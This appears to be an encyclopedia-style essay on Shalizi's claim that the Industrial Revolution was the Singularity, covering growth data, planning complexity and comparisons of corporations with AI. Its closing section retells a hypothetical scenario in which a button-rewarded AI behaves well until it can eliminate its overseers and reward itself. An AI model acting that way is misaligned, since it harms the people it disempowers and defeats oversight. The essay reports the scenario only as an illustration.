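# Cosma Shalizi's "The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone": the Industrial Revolution as the Singularity

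## What the post says, and the first dispute over its definition

*The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* is an essay of fewer than 300 words that Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, posted on the blog Three-Toed Sloth on 28 November 2010. Shalizi argues that the Singularity, which science fiction writers and futurists place a few decades ahead, has already happened. Historians call it the industrial revolution or the long nineteenth century, the period from the French Revolution to the First World War, and Shalizi dates its end to the close of 1918. It created, among other things, new kinds of markets and bureaucracies, which Shalizi describes as ceaselessly calculating but not intelligent in the way that people experience intelligence.

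"Singularity" here means a predicted break in history after which nobody can foresee human affairs. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where it means a point at which some quantity becomes infinite. In the 1950s the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann applied it to history, saying that technology seemed to be accelerating toward a point beyond which human life could not go on as before. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace the idea back further, to the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams used the doubling rate of coal extraction to derive a "Law of Acceleration", and he later predicted that progress would approach infinity by 2025 at the latest. Adams derived his law during the period that Shalizi has in mind.

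In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism that most people now associate with the word "singularity". He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far outdo any person at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is one such task, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge adopted the idea and predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He saw four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil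 gave the idea its most popular form in 2005. According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil grants that each technology levels off in an S-curve but holds that its successor climbs more steeply, so that overall progress stays exponential and human and artificial intelligence fuse in the mid-2040s.

The term "past light-cone" in Shalizi's title comes from relativity. An event's past light-cone is the set of earlier events that could have affected it by a signal travelling no faster than light. A Singularity in our past light-cone is one of the causes of the present world. Cosmology has a precedent in the Big Bang, which is a singularity in everybody's past in the classical equations.

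### Six items marked "Check"

Most of the post is a list of features that people expect of the coming Singularity. Shalizi puts a question mark after each one and answers "Check".

The first item on the list is technological growth that is exponential but so unpredictable that even geniuses fail at long-range extrapolation. Vinge had reported that writers of "hard" science fiction felt "an opaque wall across the future" because their most careful extrapolations ended in the unknowable. Shalizi replies that prediction had already reached this limit in the nineteenth century.

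Exponential growth has no singularity in the mathematician's sense, whether the curve is Shalizi's or Kurzweil's; both writers have in mind a limit on foresight. A quantity that grows in proportion to its size, dx/dt = kx, follows the curve x₀e^(kt), which is finite at every date. To reach infinity at a finite date, it must grow faster. In hyperbolic growth, for example, dx/dt = kx², and the solution x₀/(1 − kx₀t) becomes infinite at t = 1/(kx₀). Peter Erwin raised the distinction in the comments on Nielsen Hayden's *Awaiting the owl* (2010), a post on the blog Making Light that reprinted Shalizi's list.

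Shalizi next lists a massive and disorienting change in human life, extending to "our ecology, mentality and social organization", and the annihilation of the old constraints of space and time, which is nearly the phrase Victorians used about the railway and the telegraph. The next item, the "embrace" of the fusion of humanity and machines, is the vaguest of the six, and Shalizi gives no example in the text. "Embrace" could mean that industry really did bind bodies to machinery, as in factory labour, or that people of the time welcomed the prospect, as a taste for machine imagery would suggest. Both readings differ from the joining of minds and computers that Kurzweil predicts.

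The fifth item, the most important to the argument, is the creation of "vast, inhuman distributed systems of information-processing, communication and control". Shalizi identifies these as the self-regulating market system and modern bureaucracies, "public or private". The first term comes from the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who used it in *The Great Transformation* (1944) for an economy in which prices alone direct production. Such an economy must therefore treat land, labour and money as goods for sale, although nobody made them for that purpose. Shalizi files the post under a heading that shares the book's title.

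"The coldest of all cold monsters" is Nietzsche's description of the state in *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, which Shalizi extends to markets and private offices. He also says the systems treat people "like straw dogs", as heaven and earth treat all creatures in the *Tao Te Ching*. Straw dogs were ritual figures that the ancient Chinese honoured during a ceremony and then threw away, so Shalizi is accusing the systems of indifference more than cruelty. He adds that they are indifferent even to those "whose minds and bodies instantiate them", such as clerks and traders. This comes close to Vinge's second route, in which a network and its users together become a superhuman entity, except that Shalizi's networks do not become conscious.

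The last item is an "implacable drive" of these networks to expand and pull more of the world into their sphere. Shalizi concedes that "drive" is imperfect but considers it the best word available, because "agenda" and "purpose" are too anthropomorphic and hide how strange the systems are.

Shalizi closes the post by asking why science fiction keeps putting "a pale mirage" of this event in the future. His tentative answer borrows from Hegel, who wrote that the owl of Minerva, the Roman goddess of wisdom, takes flight only at dusk, meaning that philosophy understands an age when the age is ending. Shalizi suggests that it is now late afternoon, before the owl is up, and that science fiction is people's fitful dream of what they half saw during the day. The post was prompted by Felix Gilman's novel *The Half-Made World* (2010), a fantasy of the American West in which one side of an endless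 war, the Line, serves immortal railway Engines and relies on factories and regimentation.

### What a match of features can prove

Later readers have attributed much to the post that isn't in it. It doesn't use the word "corporation", although private bureaucracies clearly include the offices of large firms, and other writers made the comparison between corporations and runaway AI. Shalizi doesn't mention artificial intelligence, call markets and bureaucracies superhuman, or claim that they maximize anything. The word "mirage" shows clearly enough that Shalizi doubts the forecast, but the post doesn't argue that a superintelligent machine is impossible. Shalizi also qualifies the idea, calling it a "semi-crank pet notion" posted for lack of new thoughts, and files the post partly under "Modest Proposals", after Swift's satire.

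In an early response, *The Singularity Is Over*, the economist J. W. Mason endorsed the list but wanted to replace "self-regulating market system" with "capital". This change would strengthen Shalizi's claim. Polanyi's phrase describes a way of coordinating production, while capital, at least in the Marxist tradition, is wealth whose nature is to grow. The substitution therefore moves the drive to expand from the sixth item into the definition of the fifth. Mason's quotation also ends just before the parenthesis in which Shalizi hedges the word "drive".

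The post argues that a Singularity is an event with certain features, that the long nineteenth century had them, and that it was therefore the Singularity. Such a match can show that the description fits, but it cannot show that the description is complete or that nothing else fits it.

Commenters on Nielsen Hayden's entry raised the second weakness. One put the Singularity at Gutenberg's press, another in Sumer 5,000 years ago, and Alter S. Reiss at the Neolithic revolution, when farming, cities, armies and priests replaced a way of life that had changed little for tens of thousands of years. Andrew Plotkin proposed a series running from language through agriculture and writing to computers. Some of Shalizi's items fit these cases, since farming transformed ecology, mentality and social organization. Others distinguish the Industrial Revolution better, because no Neolithic village had a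 self-regulating market system and no message in Sumer travelled much faster than its messenger. Still, if several periods pass most of the test, Shalizi has described a kind of event that recurs and may well happen again. The claim then weakens from "the Singularity has happened" to "a singularity has happened", which Vinge could accept without giving up his forecast.

The science fiction writer Terry Bisson, who reached the same thesis separately, tried to rule out that possibility in *the singularity*. His example is a mother who was born in a small Kentucky town, first heard Caruso on a hand-cranked record and lived to take a telephone call from Thailand. Bisson's curve begins with print, climbs almost vertically around 1900 and then flattens, so he treats the internet as only a refinement of the telephone and the television. This is an empirical claim about the twentieth century that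 Shalizi's list does not contain, though Mason makes a similar one about slowing innovation.

### Whether a Singularity needs a superhuman mind

The first real dispute was over the other weakness, completeness. Vinge had answered the point before Shalizi raised it. In the 1993 essay, he noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, and added: "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." Without it, he wrote, there would only be a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. In *The Technological Singularity*, the notes for a talk given four months before Shalizi's post, Vinge (2010) wrote that the Singularity would differ in kind from the Industrial Revolution and the development of agriculture, because the most intelligent actors afterwards "would be beyond us". He thought the precedents worth considering were biological: the rise of humans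 among the animals, and the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new life forms about half a billion years ago.

The novelist Charles Stross took the same position in the comments on Nielsen Hayden's entry. He wrote that Vinge originally defined the Singularity as the emergence of a human-equivalent AI that can repeatedly upgrade itself. This is narrower than Vinge's 1993 account, in which three of the four routes to the Singularity involve human beings or their brains. But the broader account does not help Shalizi much, because all four routes lead to greater-than-human intelligence, which is not on the checklist.

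The New Atlantis carried a different objection on its Text Patterns blog. If a Singularity can happen without anyone noticing, or if people can debate whether it happened, then it is not the one its "worshippers" hope for: "The unrecognized eschaton is no eschaton at all." (The eschaton is the final event of history in religious prophecy.) This is a fair objection to Bisson, who writes that "we missed it", but a weaker one to Shalizi, whose post calls the event "plainly, even intrusively, visible". People of the time noticed the upheaval too, though they lacked the label. Nielsen Hayden quotes an aphorism in which Nietzsche lists the press, the machine, the railway and the telegraph as premises whose thousand-year conclusion nobody had yet dared to draw. The objection does establish that believers in a coming transcendence would find the industrial revolution a disappointing substitute, but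 Shalizi has no reason to deny that.

Shalizi's list supports a reply to Vinge and Stross about the definition, though he did not spell it out. People came to regard the Singularity as momentous because it would defeat prediction, overturn ways of living, and subject human beings to processes that operate without regard for them. If all of that happened in the nineteenth century without a superhuman mind, then none of it requires one. Defining the Singularity by these effects is also close to von Neumann's older sense of the word, which scholars can use without confusion. For example, Musgrave and Nexon's *Singularity or Aberration* (2013), a reply to two fellow scholars of international relations, proposes that the nineteenth century may have been "a Singularity" in which industrial take-off changed how politics, culture and economics relate, and no argument in that exchange depends on a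 thinking machine.

The reply works against the inference that vast, unforeseeable change implies a superior intellect. It is weaker against Vinge's central claim, which is about comprehension. Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight, and supposes that people would be in the dog's position after the Singularity. The changes of the nineteenth century surprised the people who lived through them, but their descendants understand those changes well enough to write histories of them. Russell Letson, another commenter at Making Light, made the same distinction. He argued that even agriculture and writing left the fundamentals of human nature alone, whereas a true Singularity would produce something our minds could not grasp at all. To answer this objection, Shalizi's side would have to argue that nobody really understands markets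 and bureaucracies either. *Vico's Singularity*, a later essay in Programmable Mutter, the newsletter of Shalizi's collaborator Henry Farrell, does argue this, but the 2010 post only calls the systems strange.

So Vinge and Stross are right about what they mean by "Singularity", and by their definition none occurred in the period Shalizi describes. Shalizi's historical claim must still be judged on its own evidence.

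### Science fiction and the power to change ourselves

Several of the first readers were more interested in the post's closing question about science fiction than in its definition. Nielsen Hayden thought the post might explain why the genre keeps returning to the nineteenth century, a topic of discussion at the time because of steampunk, fiction set among imaginary Victorian machines. Farrell (2010), a political scientist, took this up in *The Goggles Do Nothing*, on the group blog Crooked Timber. He argued that science fiction descends as much from the "condition of England" novel, in which the fortunes of characters stand for the state of society, as from *Frankenstein*. On this view, William Gibson and Bruce Sterling's *The Difference Engine*, set in a Victorian Britain with mechanical computers, is a Singularity novel whose emerging entity is a baroque version of Shalizi's cold monsters.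 Farrell complained that most later steampunk kept the visual style, such as the goggles, but dropped the social inquiry.

Peter Frase (2010), in *Social Science Fiction*, answered the same day with a more formal comparison. In his account, social science starts from particular facts and works toward large forces that nobody can see directly, while science fiction starts from assumed forces and works out particular events, much as a statistician uses a fitted model to generate a single prediction. The prediction will be wrong in its details but may still reveal something about the model. On this view, Shalizi's "mirage" is more useful than the post allows, since a story set in the future can be a way of examining forces already at work.

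Shalizi (2010) returned to the subject on 9 December in *These seeming anchorages are themselves but floating seaweed*, which quotes at length from *Thought and Change*, a mid-1960s book by the philosopher and anthropologist Ernest Gellner. Gellner argued that philosophers have tried to anchor values in something fixed, such as human needs or the true nature of man. Those anchors held in practice only because needs changed slowly and nobody controlled them. Industrial society can alter human needs, and something variable cannot fix the value of anything else. Gellner thought the resulting vertigo was justified and even healthy, and he drew from it a case for liberty, understood as keeping possibilities open.

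Shalizi agrees with Gellner's main point but remarks that Gellner's confidence about meeting basic human needs now sounds complacent. Shalizi writes that by 1848 at the latest, it was plain that scientific knowledge had greatly widened the range of possible societies. "How then should we live?" became a practical question because people had gained the power to change themselves and were steadily gaining more. Shalizi says that science fiction at its best is about that question.

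This picture differs noticeably from the one in the first post, where people are the straw dogs of systems that expand regardless of them. It is also closer to what Good and Vinge had in mind, since a society that can remake its own members has at least a slow, collective form of self-modification. The two posts are compatible if humanity in general has the power to change itself while markets and bureaucracies determine much of how that power is used. Shalizi does not say who the "we" in the second post is, though he points out that Gellner's use of the first person plural had aged badly.

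## The historical record: how far the checklist holds

Historians can measure three of Shalizi's six items, at least roughly: the growth of technology, the change in how people live, and the shrinking of distance. The evidence is fullest for growth, although economists have to use output per person as a stand-in for technology.

The standard world estimates come from the Maddison Project, which continues the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024) reports that world output per person rose by 1,271 per cent between 1820 and 2020, nearly a fourteenfold increase, or about 1.3 per cent a year. Some places had grown earlier, but the world economy as a whole began to accelerate only after 1820.

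British records go back much further. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, starts from Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of English property in 1086. He finds that output per person grew by 0.13 per cent a year until 1700 and by 0.48 per cent from 1700 to 1870. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, used annual figures beginning in 1270 and fitted a trend whose growth rate changes at a few dates. Their trend rises by 0.03 per cent a year before 1663, 0.84 per cent from 1663 to 1707, 0.27 per cent from 1707 to 1822, and 1.03 per cent after that.

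Such small percentages are easier to compare as doubling times, which are roughly 69 divided by the annual percentage. At 0.04 per cent a year, close to Crafts and Mills's figure for the centuries before 1663, output per person takes about 1,700 years to double, too slowly for anyone to notice in their lifetime. At 1.5 per cent, a little above the world average since 1820, it takes about 46 years, and many people live long enough to see it happen.

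The early decades of industrialization were much nearer to the first case than the second. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole had estimated a dramatic take-off in the late eighteenth century, but Crafts and Harley (1992), in *Output growth and the British industrial revolution*, revised those estimates sharply downward. They estimate that total British output grew by 0.64 per cent a year from 1760 to 1780, when the population was growing almost as fast. Growth rose to 1.38 per cent a year from 1780 to 1801, still only about 0.4 points faster than population. Crafts and Mills, using newer data, also find a gradual acceleration.

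Growth also started before the factories. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson estimate in *When Did Growth Begin?* (2025) that English productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew by about 2 per cent a decade until 1800 and by 5 per cent a decade between 1810 and 1860. Broadberry finds that output per person grew slightly faster after the Black Death than in the first half of the nineteenth century. But the plague raised incomes by killing people and leaving more land for the survivors, so that kind of growth could not continue indefinitely. In the nineteenth century, income and population rose together, and Britain had fewer and milder reversals than its neighbours. The break Shalizi describes is therefore real, but it took more than a century to develop.

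### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Hyperbolic growth, unlike the exponential growth on Shalizi's list, reaches infinity at a finite date, because in its simplest form each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A quantity that keeps growing at 1 per cent a year reaches about 2.7 times its original size after 100 years. If a second quantity starts at the same size and the same rate, but its growth rate rises in proportion to its size, it doubles by year 50, when it is growing at 2 per cent a year. It doubles again by year 75, and a third time by the middle of year 88. By year 99 it is a hundred times its original size, and at year 100 the formula reaches infinity.

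Some long-run series look more like the second quantity. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted 2,000 years of world population to a hyperbolic curve that became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They chose the day as a joke, but the curve fitted the data well. Population growth then peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and fell by half over the next half-century, so the projection soon became inaccurate. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer extended the population data back a million years and found that the growth rate had been roughly proportional to the population for most of that time. He attributed this to a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, and better ideas allow the land to support more people.

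David Roodman, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, applied the same approach to world economic output since 10,000 BCE. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the growth rate depends on output raised to a power, B. If B is 0, growth is exponential, and if B is 1, it follows the second quantity in the example above. Any value above 0 makes output reach infinity at a finite date. Roodman estimates B at 0.55. He also allows for random shocks such as plagues, hoping to make infinity merely possible, but it remains almost certain in the fitted model, with a median date of 2047. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman calls this an impossible future. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and could either speed up greatly or collapse.

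Critics dispute both the fit and its meaning. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, tested Kremer's finding that growth was proportional to size and rejected it. Roodman replied that this rules out only a B of 1, while any B above 0 still produces a singularity. Some critics instead see a long stagnation followed by one fairly quick shift to a roughly constant growth rate. The record of the richest economies after that shift supports this view, as American output per person has grown by about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820.

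Another objection is that the feedback loop broke. A commenter on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* pointed out that Kremer's pattern holds only until about two centuries ago, because people above a certain income stopped turning economic gains into more children. Davidson makes the same point theoretically in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. If new ideas become harder to find, the population must grow exponentially just to keep growth constant, so it is unsurprising that growth has not sped up since 1880. It could speed up again if more output again led to more people.

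The hyperbolic fit also depends most on data that are weak. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BCE is an estimated four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 each. Until about 1800 such a series mostly tracks population, so a good fit to it reveals little about how people lived. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky, who has used the accelerating pattern in his own arguments about this century, calls the fit reasonable but ambiguous.

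Roodman's model is most useful to Shalizi where it underpredicts industrial-era growth. The Industrial Revolution looks like a small ripple on a graph scaled to suit the model's hyperbolic curve, which would make it a poor candidate for a Singularity. Roodman checked this by fitting the model only to data up to 1700, and found that actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its predictions. He repeated the test for 1870 and 1913, each time including the earlier growth, and actual output was above the 90th percentile both times. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth "broke with the past", even by the standard of a model that already predicts acceleration.

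### Welfare, distance and prediction

Output per person measures only part of what Shalizi calls a transformation in human life. In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser looked for wider measures that scholars have estimated over thousands of years. He chose six: life expectancy at birth, output per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, energy use per person, the capacity to make war, and the share of people living in democracies. He used the capacity to make war as a proxy for technology in general, reasoning that a society able to fly bombs across the world can also fly food and passengers.

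Between 1000 BCE and 2000 CE, all six measures change little until about 1800 and then rise sharply. Average life expectancy, for example, probably stayed within a range of about five years before industrialization, and has since risen by about 36 years. Muehlhauser found no other event in recorded history with a comparable effect. By his estimate, the Black Death killed nearly a tenth of the world's population, yet it had no lasting effect on the six measures.

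The flat early part of these curves is less certain than the later upturn. The poverty estimates begin in 1820, and Muehlhauser assumed slow, steady improvement before then. The democracy ratings begin in 1800, and he assigned zero to every earlier year. His figures for energy and war-making cover only the most developed regions of East and West. He also found no usable long-run data on happiness or social ties, which are close to what Shalizi means by "mentality and social organization". He warns that the Industrial Revolution may not have caused all the changes that followed it. Still, even large errors in the early figures would be small compared with the rise.

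The claim about space and time holds very well for information. News of Lincoln's assassination in April 1865 took twelve days to reach London by ship. Engineers completed a lasting transatlantic telegraph cable the following year, after which such news could arrive the same day. Travel sped up more slowly. Railways and steamships shortened journeys greatly, but Muehlhauser describes trips to any part of the world going from weeks or months to hours, which required aircraft and came well after 1918.

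The economist William Stanley Jevons's forecast for British coal is a good Victorian example of failed prediction. In *The Coal Question* (1865), Jevons calculated that if British coal use kept growing by 3.5 per cent a year, it would rise from about 84 million tons in 1861 to about 2,600 million in 1961. He saw that the mines could never supply so much. Since he expected no other fuel to replace coal, he concluded that its rising cost would halt Britain's progress. British coal output peaked in 1913 at less than 300 million tons, but the economy kept growing on oil, gas and more efficient engines.

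An observation by the economic historian Brad DeLong gives a better reason than one bad forecast to think that forecasting had become harder. In *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013), he notes that before 1800 an economy worked much the same way at the end of a century as at the beginning. A forecaster then could do well by predicting no economic change. Industrialization made that forecast useless, and Jevons's mistake suggests that extending the current trend was not a safe replacement.

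### Was it over by 1918?

Shalizi gives no reason for his end date. Several commenters on Nielsen Hayden's post thought it made sense politically. Nielsen Hayden agreed "without reservation" with one who called the First World War the axis on which our world has turned. Stross pointed out that hereditary rulers had held real authority in most of the great powers until the war.

The date is much harder to defend on economic grounds. In DeLong's estimates, which Muehlhauser uses, world output per person was no more than about $200 in 1800 (at 1990 prices), $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000. It grew three- to fourfold in the nineteenth century and nearly tenfold in the twentieth. These estimates show a larger total rise than the Maddison Project's, so the exact multiples are doubtful, but most of the increase clearly came in the twentieth century.

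DeLong nevertheless endorses Shalizi's thesis and reprints the whole post. He agrees that a great rupture has already happened but divides it into two stages. The first, from 1750 to 1870, opened the possibilities, and the second, from 1870 to 2010, set the patterns into which the world is likely to grow. Even then he considered the process unfinished, because at least a quarter of humanity still lived in ways hard to distinguish from those of pre-industrial people. In an introduction added when he reposted the essay, DeLong dates "the real singularity" to 1776–1914. This is closer to Shalizi, but it fits poorly with an essay that puts half of the story after 1870. It fits even less well with *The Hinge of Human History* (2023), in which DeLong writes that the world economy of 1870 still belonged more to the Middle Ages than to its future. If that is right, less than fifty years of the main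 transformation had passed by 1918.

The economist Robert Gordon, in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), also places the greatest change late, between 1870 and 1970. In that century American households acquired electricity, running water, cars and modern medicine, and Gordon argues that most of these improvements could happen only once. His dates support Shalizi against people who think change is always accelerating, but about half of the century falls after Shalizi says the Singularity ended.

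A similar dispute arose in 2010 in the comments on Farrell's *More on Sociology and Science Fiction*. One commenter argued that a visitor from 1960 would find the material world of 2010 almost completely familiar, but someone moved from 1870 to 1920 would not find the same. Another replied that gender roles had changed far more since 1960 than in the fifty years before, and the first conceded the point.

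Much of the disagreement comes from treating a change in the rate of growth and its accumulated results as the same event. The rate in the leading economies had risen by the mid-nineteenth century, and the last surprisingly high figure for world output in Roodman's tests is for 1913. 1918 is therefore a reasonable date by which the acceleration had taken hold. But most people felt the effects on income, health and travel later, and many are still waiting for them. In his later work with Farrell, Shalizi himself treats the process as continuing.

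### One transition among several

Commenters on Nielsen Hayden's post objected that the Industrial Revolution was only one of a series, and a correct date would not answer that objection. One commenter added that industrialization seems bigger than farming or writing only because it is closer to us "in the rearview mirror".

Muehlhauser's comparison answers this question for recorded history but not for anything earlier. His charts cover the spread of printing in the fifteenth century, and none of the six measures bends there. Printing may have helped cause the later rise, since productivity in England began to grow about 150 years after Gutenberg, but it was not itself a break of similar size. Writing and farming began before his charts do. He considers farming the only serious rival but largely leaves it aside because the data on human welfare in that period are so limited.

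In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson tried to put the earlier transitions on the same scale by modelling two million years of world output as a sequence of exponential "growth modes", each with its own doubling time. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and about every 900 years under farming. The fitted doubling time for industry is about six years. The world economy has never sustained that pace, and by Roodman's figures its output took the 19 years to 2019 to double, so the six-year figure is the pace Hanson's curve is heading towards. Each mode grows more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson inferred that another transition may follow, to a mode with a doubling time measured in days.

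If Hanson is right, the Industrial Revolution was one of a series of singularities rather than the only one. His model is closer to Roodman's than it first appears because, as Roodman notes, a long enough series of ever-faster growth modes, each exponential, would also reach infinity. Shalizi's thesis fits best with the third reading, in which a long stagnation gave way once to steady growth. All three curves fit the past tolerably well but give completely different predictions for the next century.

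Hanson's inference rests on two jumps, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, and the evidence for the first is very thin. Two cases are enough to show that growth rates can change by a large factor, but too few to establish a pattern. We can therefore use the economic record to estimate the size and approximate date of the last break, but not to tell whether a larger one is coming. The last break would also have been hard to predict from earlier data. Roodman's model, fitted to everything up to 1700, put the chance of an economy as large as the actual economy of 1820 at about one in twenty.

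## Markets, bureaucracies and corporations as optimizers: the theory

Markets and bureaucracies that calculate without being intelligent are the most important item on Shalizi's list. Economists had explained long before how a market might do this. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, and that much of it is too local and short-lived for anyone to collect. In his example, if a tin mine fails or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin, the price rises, and users everywhere economize on it without knowing why. Hayek compared the price system to a telecommunications network that nobody had designed.

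This is calculation in a fairly literal sense, because the price combines many separate facts into one figure that people can act on. But an optimizer must also search possible actions for those that score highest on some measure, and nobody chose a measure for Hayek's tin market.

### The planner's problem

Shalizi (2012) asked whether a computer could do deliberately what markets do without a plan. He wrote the essay, *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, for a Crooked Timber seminar on *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about Soviet economists who hoped to plan the economy mathematically. Their method was linear programming, which the mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had invented in the 1930s. A planner using it gives each product a value and lists how much of each resource it uses, then looks for the combination of outputs with the highest total value that the available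 resources can produce.

Suppose a workshop has 100 metres of cloth and 80 hours of labour. A sheet takes two metres and one hour, a shirt takes one metre and one hour, and the planners value a sheet at 3 points and a shirt at 2. The best plan is 20 sheets and 60 shirts, worth 180 points. One more metre of cloth would allow 21 sheets and 59 shirts, worth 181, so a metre of cloth has a "shadow price" of one point. An extra hour of labour is also worth one point. Some of Spufford's economists hope to announce such prices and let factories trade freely, but Shalizi notes that computing the best prices is as hard as computing the best plan.

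A national plan has the same form but many more products. The economist Alec Nove reported 12 million distinct products in the Soviet Union of 1983. Planners must also treat a coat in Smolensk and a coat in Moscow as different goods, or the plan will leave out transport. With only a thousand locations, they must choose 12 billion quantities.

Shalizi gives the number of arithmetic steps as proportional to (m + n)^(3/2) · n² · log(1/ε), where n is the number of quantities, m is the number of constraints and ε is the permitted error. This is the standard guarantee for interior-point methods, which improve a trial plan in rounds. The number of rounds grows with the square root of m + n, and each round takes about (m + n)n² steps. If the number of constraints grows no faster than the number of goods, the total grows as n^3.5. A thousand times more goods therefore requires about 32 billion (1,000^3.5)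 times more work, which Shalizi rounds to 30 billion. If a computer could solve the 12-million-good problem in one second, it would need about a thousand years to solve the 12-billion-good problem.

The arithmetic is correct, but the thousand years is not a reliable forecast. The formula gives an upper limit that holds for even the hardest linear programmes. Applied to the smaller problem, it gives about 6 × 10²⁴ steps, or two million years at 100 billion steps a second. Yet Shalizi reports that commercial software of 2012 solved problems of that size in minutes, since in practice each constraint usually involves only a few of the variables. His estimate therefore combines a measured time for easier problems with a growth rate for the hardest ones. Algorithms have also improved in theory. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song published one whose number of steps grows at roughly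 the 2.4th power of the problem's size. This would reduce the thousand years to about six months, but the algorithm relies on methods of matrix multiplication too cumbersome for practical use.

Shalizi considered whether the structure of an economy might provide a shortcut, but argued that the plan can't break up into independent parts because every industry draws on the same limited supply of labour. This rules out complete separation, but leaves open how much a solver could gain from partial separation. In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), a reply to his critics, he describes the obstacles as "about scale, not principle" and expects the range of feasible planning to widen as computers improve. He still rejects the computer scientist Paul Cockshott's claim to have shown that central planning was already tractable. Cockshott's method adds up the resources needed for a given list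 of outputs, which is easy, but it doesn't solve the harder problem of choosing the outputs and the techniques.

Faster computers would not solve the other planning problems Shalizi raises. Factory managers lie to planners about what they can produce. Someone must also weigh millions of goods against one another, deciding, for example, how many towels a winter coat is worth. No dictator has preferences that detailed. Voters could compare only summaries of rival plans, so officials would fill in the details according to their own values.

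### Why markets do not solve it either

Markets do not attempt the planners' calculation. Shalizi observes that if planners divided the economy into small problems and gave each to its own processor, every processor would be very much like a firm, and the mismatches between them would be very much like "the anarchy of the market". Prices make each firm take some account of the others, but they do not make the firms jointly compute the best plan.

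Rob Axtell, who models economies on computers, showed that traders bargaining in pairs can approach a set of equilibrium prices with an amount of work that grows only as the square of the number of goods. With a thousand times more goods, the traders have a million times more work to divide among themselves. But the equilibrium they reach depends on the path they took, so the market is fast because it solves a different and easier problem.

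The economic theorems showing that markets reach efficient outcomes fail where production has increasing returns. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs almost as much empty as full, and nobody can run half a steel mill at half the cost. No general method finds the best plan under such conditions. Competitive markets don't find it either, and tend to produce monopolies. Shalizi remarks that his own university, Carnegie Mellon, owes its existence to Andrew Carnegie's skill and luck in exploiting increasing returns in steel.

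A market also responds to people's needs only as far as they have money to spend. If it is an optimizer, its objective gives a rich person's whim more weight than a poor person's hunger. Shalizi blames this on inequality, not on exchange itself, and argues that markets would work better if people had roughly similar amounts to spend.

Firms come closer to being optimizers. They also coordinate much of the economy, as Herbert Simon pointed out in 1991. Simon imagined a visitor from Mars whose telescope shows organizations as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. Most of the picture would be green in either the United States or the Soviet Union. A firm can plan because profit gives it a goal that is "both unambiguous and blinkered". But Shalizi adds that a firm is not a single actor with coherent aims, and that it behaves like one only when someone has organized it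 to.

Shalizi ends the essay by considering whether people can control such systems. He accepts Marx's picture of capitalism as a human product that confronts each person as an alien force, and he calls its ends, so far as it has any, inhuman but not superhuman. He extends this description to every structure that arises from people acting in large numbers, including a democratic state, which its own citizens may find as cold as any market. In his view, people cannot get rid of these "alien powers", but they can find out how a particular one is hurting them and use another to check it. That can mean using markets more, taking a service off the market, giving workers a vote inside the firm, or using the law to stop majorities from censoring speech.

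This control is limited, and it depends on having rival powers to set against each other. Shalizi himself sees a threat to it. He expects those who run capitalism to claim more and more of what it produces, because planning is not a workable alternative.

### Corporations as runaway AI

Other writers turned this picture of inhuman systems into a comparison between corporations and artificial intelligence. Charles Stross came close to this comparison in December 2010, within two weeks of Shalizi's post. His blog post "Invaders from Mars" describes corporations as hive organisms that seek growth and profit and avoid pain, meaning lawsuits, prosecution and falling share prices. He concludes that human beings are living in the aftermath of an alien invasion. Stross knew of Shalizi's list, since he had disputed its definition of the Singularity at Making Light, but he does not credit it in the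 post.

Two economists quickly objected. Boudreaux (2010), in *Open Letter to Charlie Stross*, replied that Stross's description fits governments much better, since a customer can refuse to deal with a firm but a subject cannot refuse the state. This objection applies more to Stross than to Shalizi, who had included public bureaucracies from the start. Paul Krugman's reply, reprinted in Futurismic's *Aliens among us* (2010), is more damaging. He argued that in the financial crisis greedy individuals used firms such as Lehman Brothers to enrich themselves and often destroyed the firms in the process, which a hive mind that cared about its own survival would have prevented.

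The explicit comparison with AI appears in Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, a 2013 post on the writer Tim Maly's blog. It starts with a scenario from an article about human extinction. People reward an AI by pressing a button whenever it answers correctly, and the AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to get rid of them and press the button itself. The post suggests that profit may have worked like the button. For a long time firms could make money most easily by inventing useful things, so profit and human welfare rose together. Once firms were powerful enough to reshape laws and markets, they had an easier way to profit. Despite its title, the post does not mention Shalizi, and it was, in its own words, "hastily thrown together".

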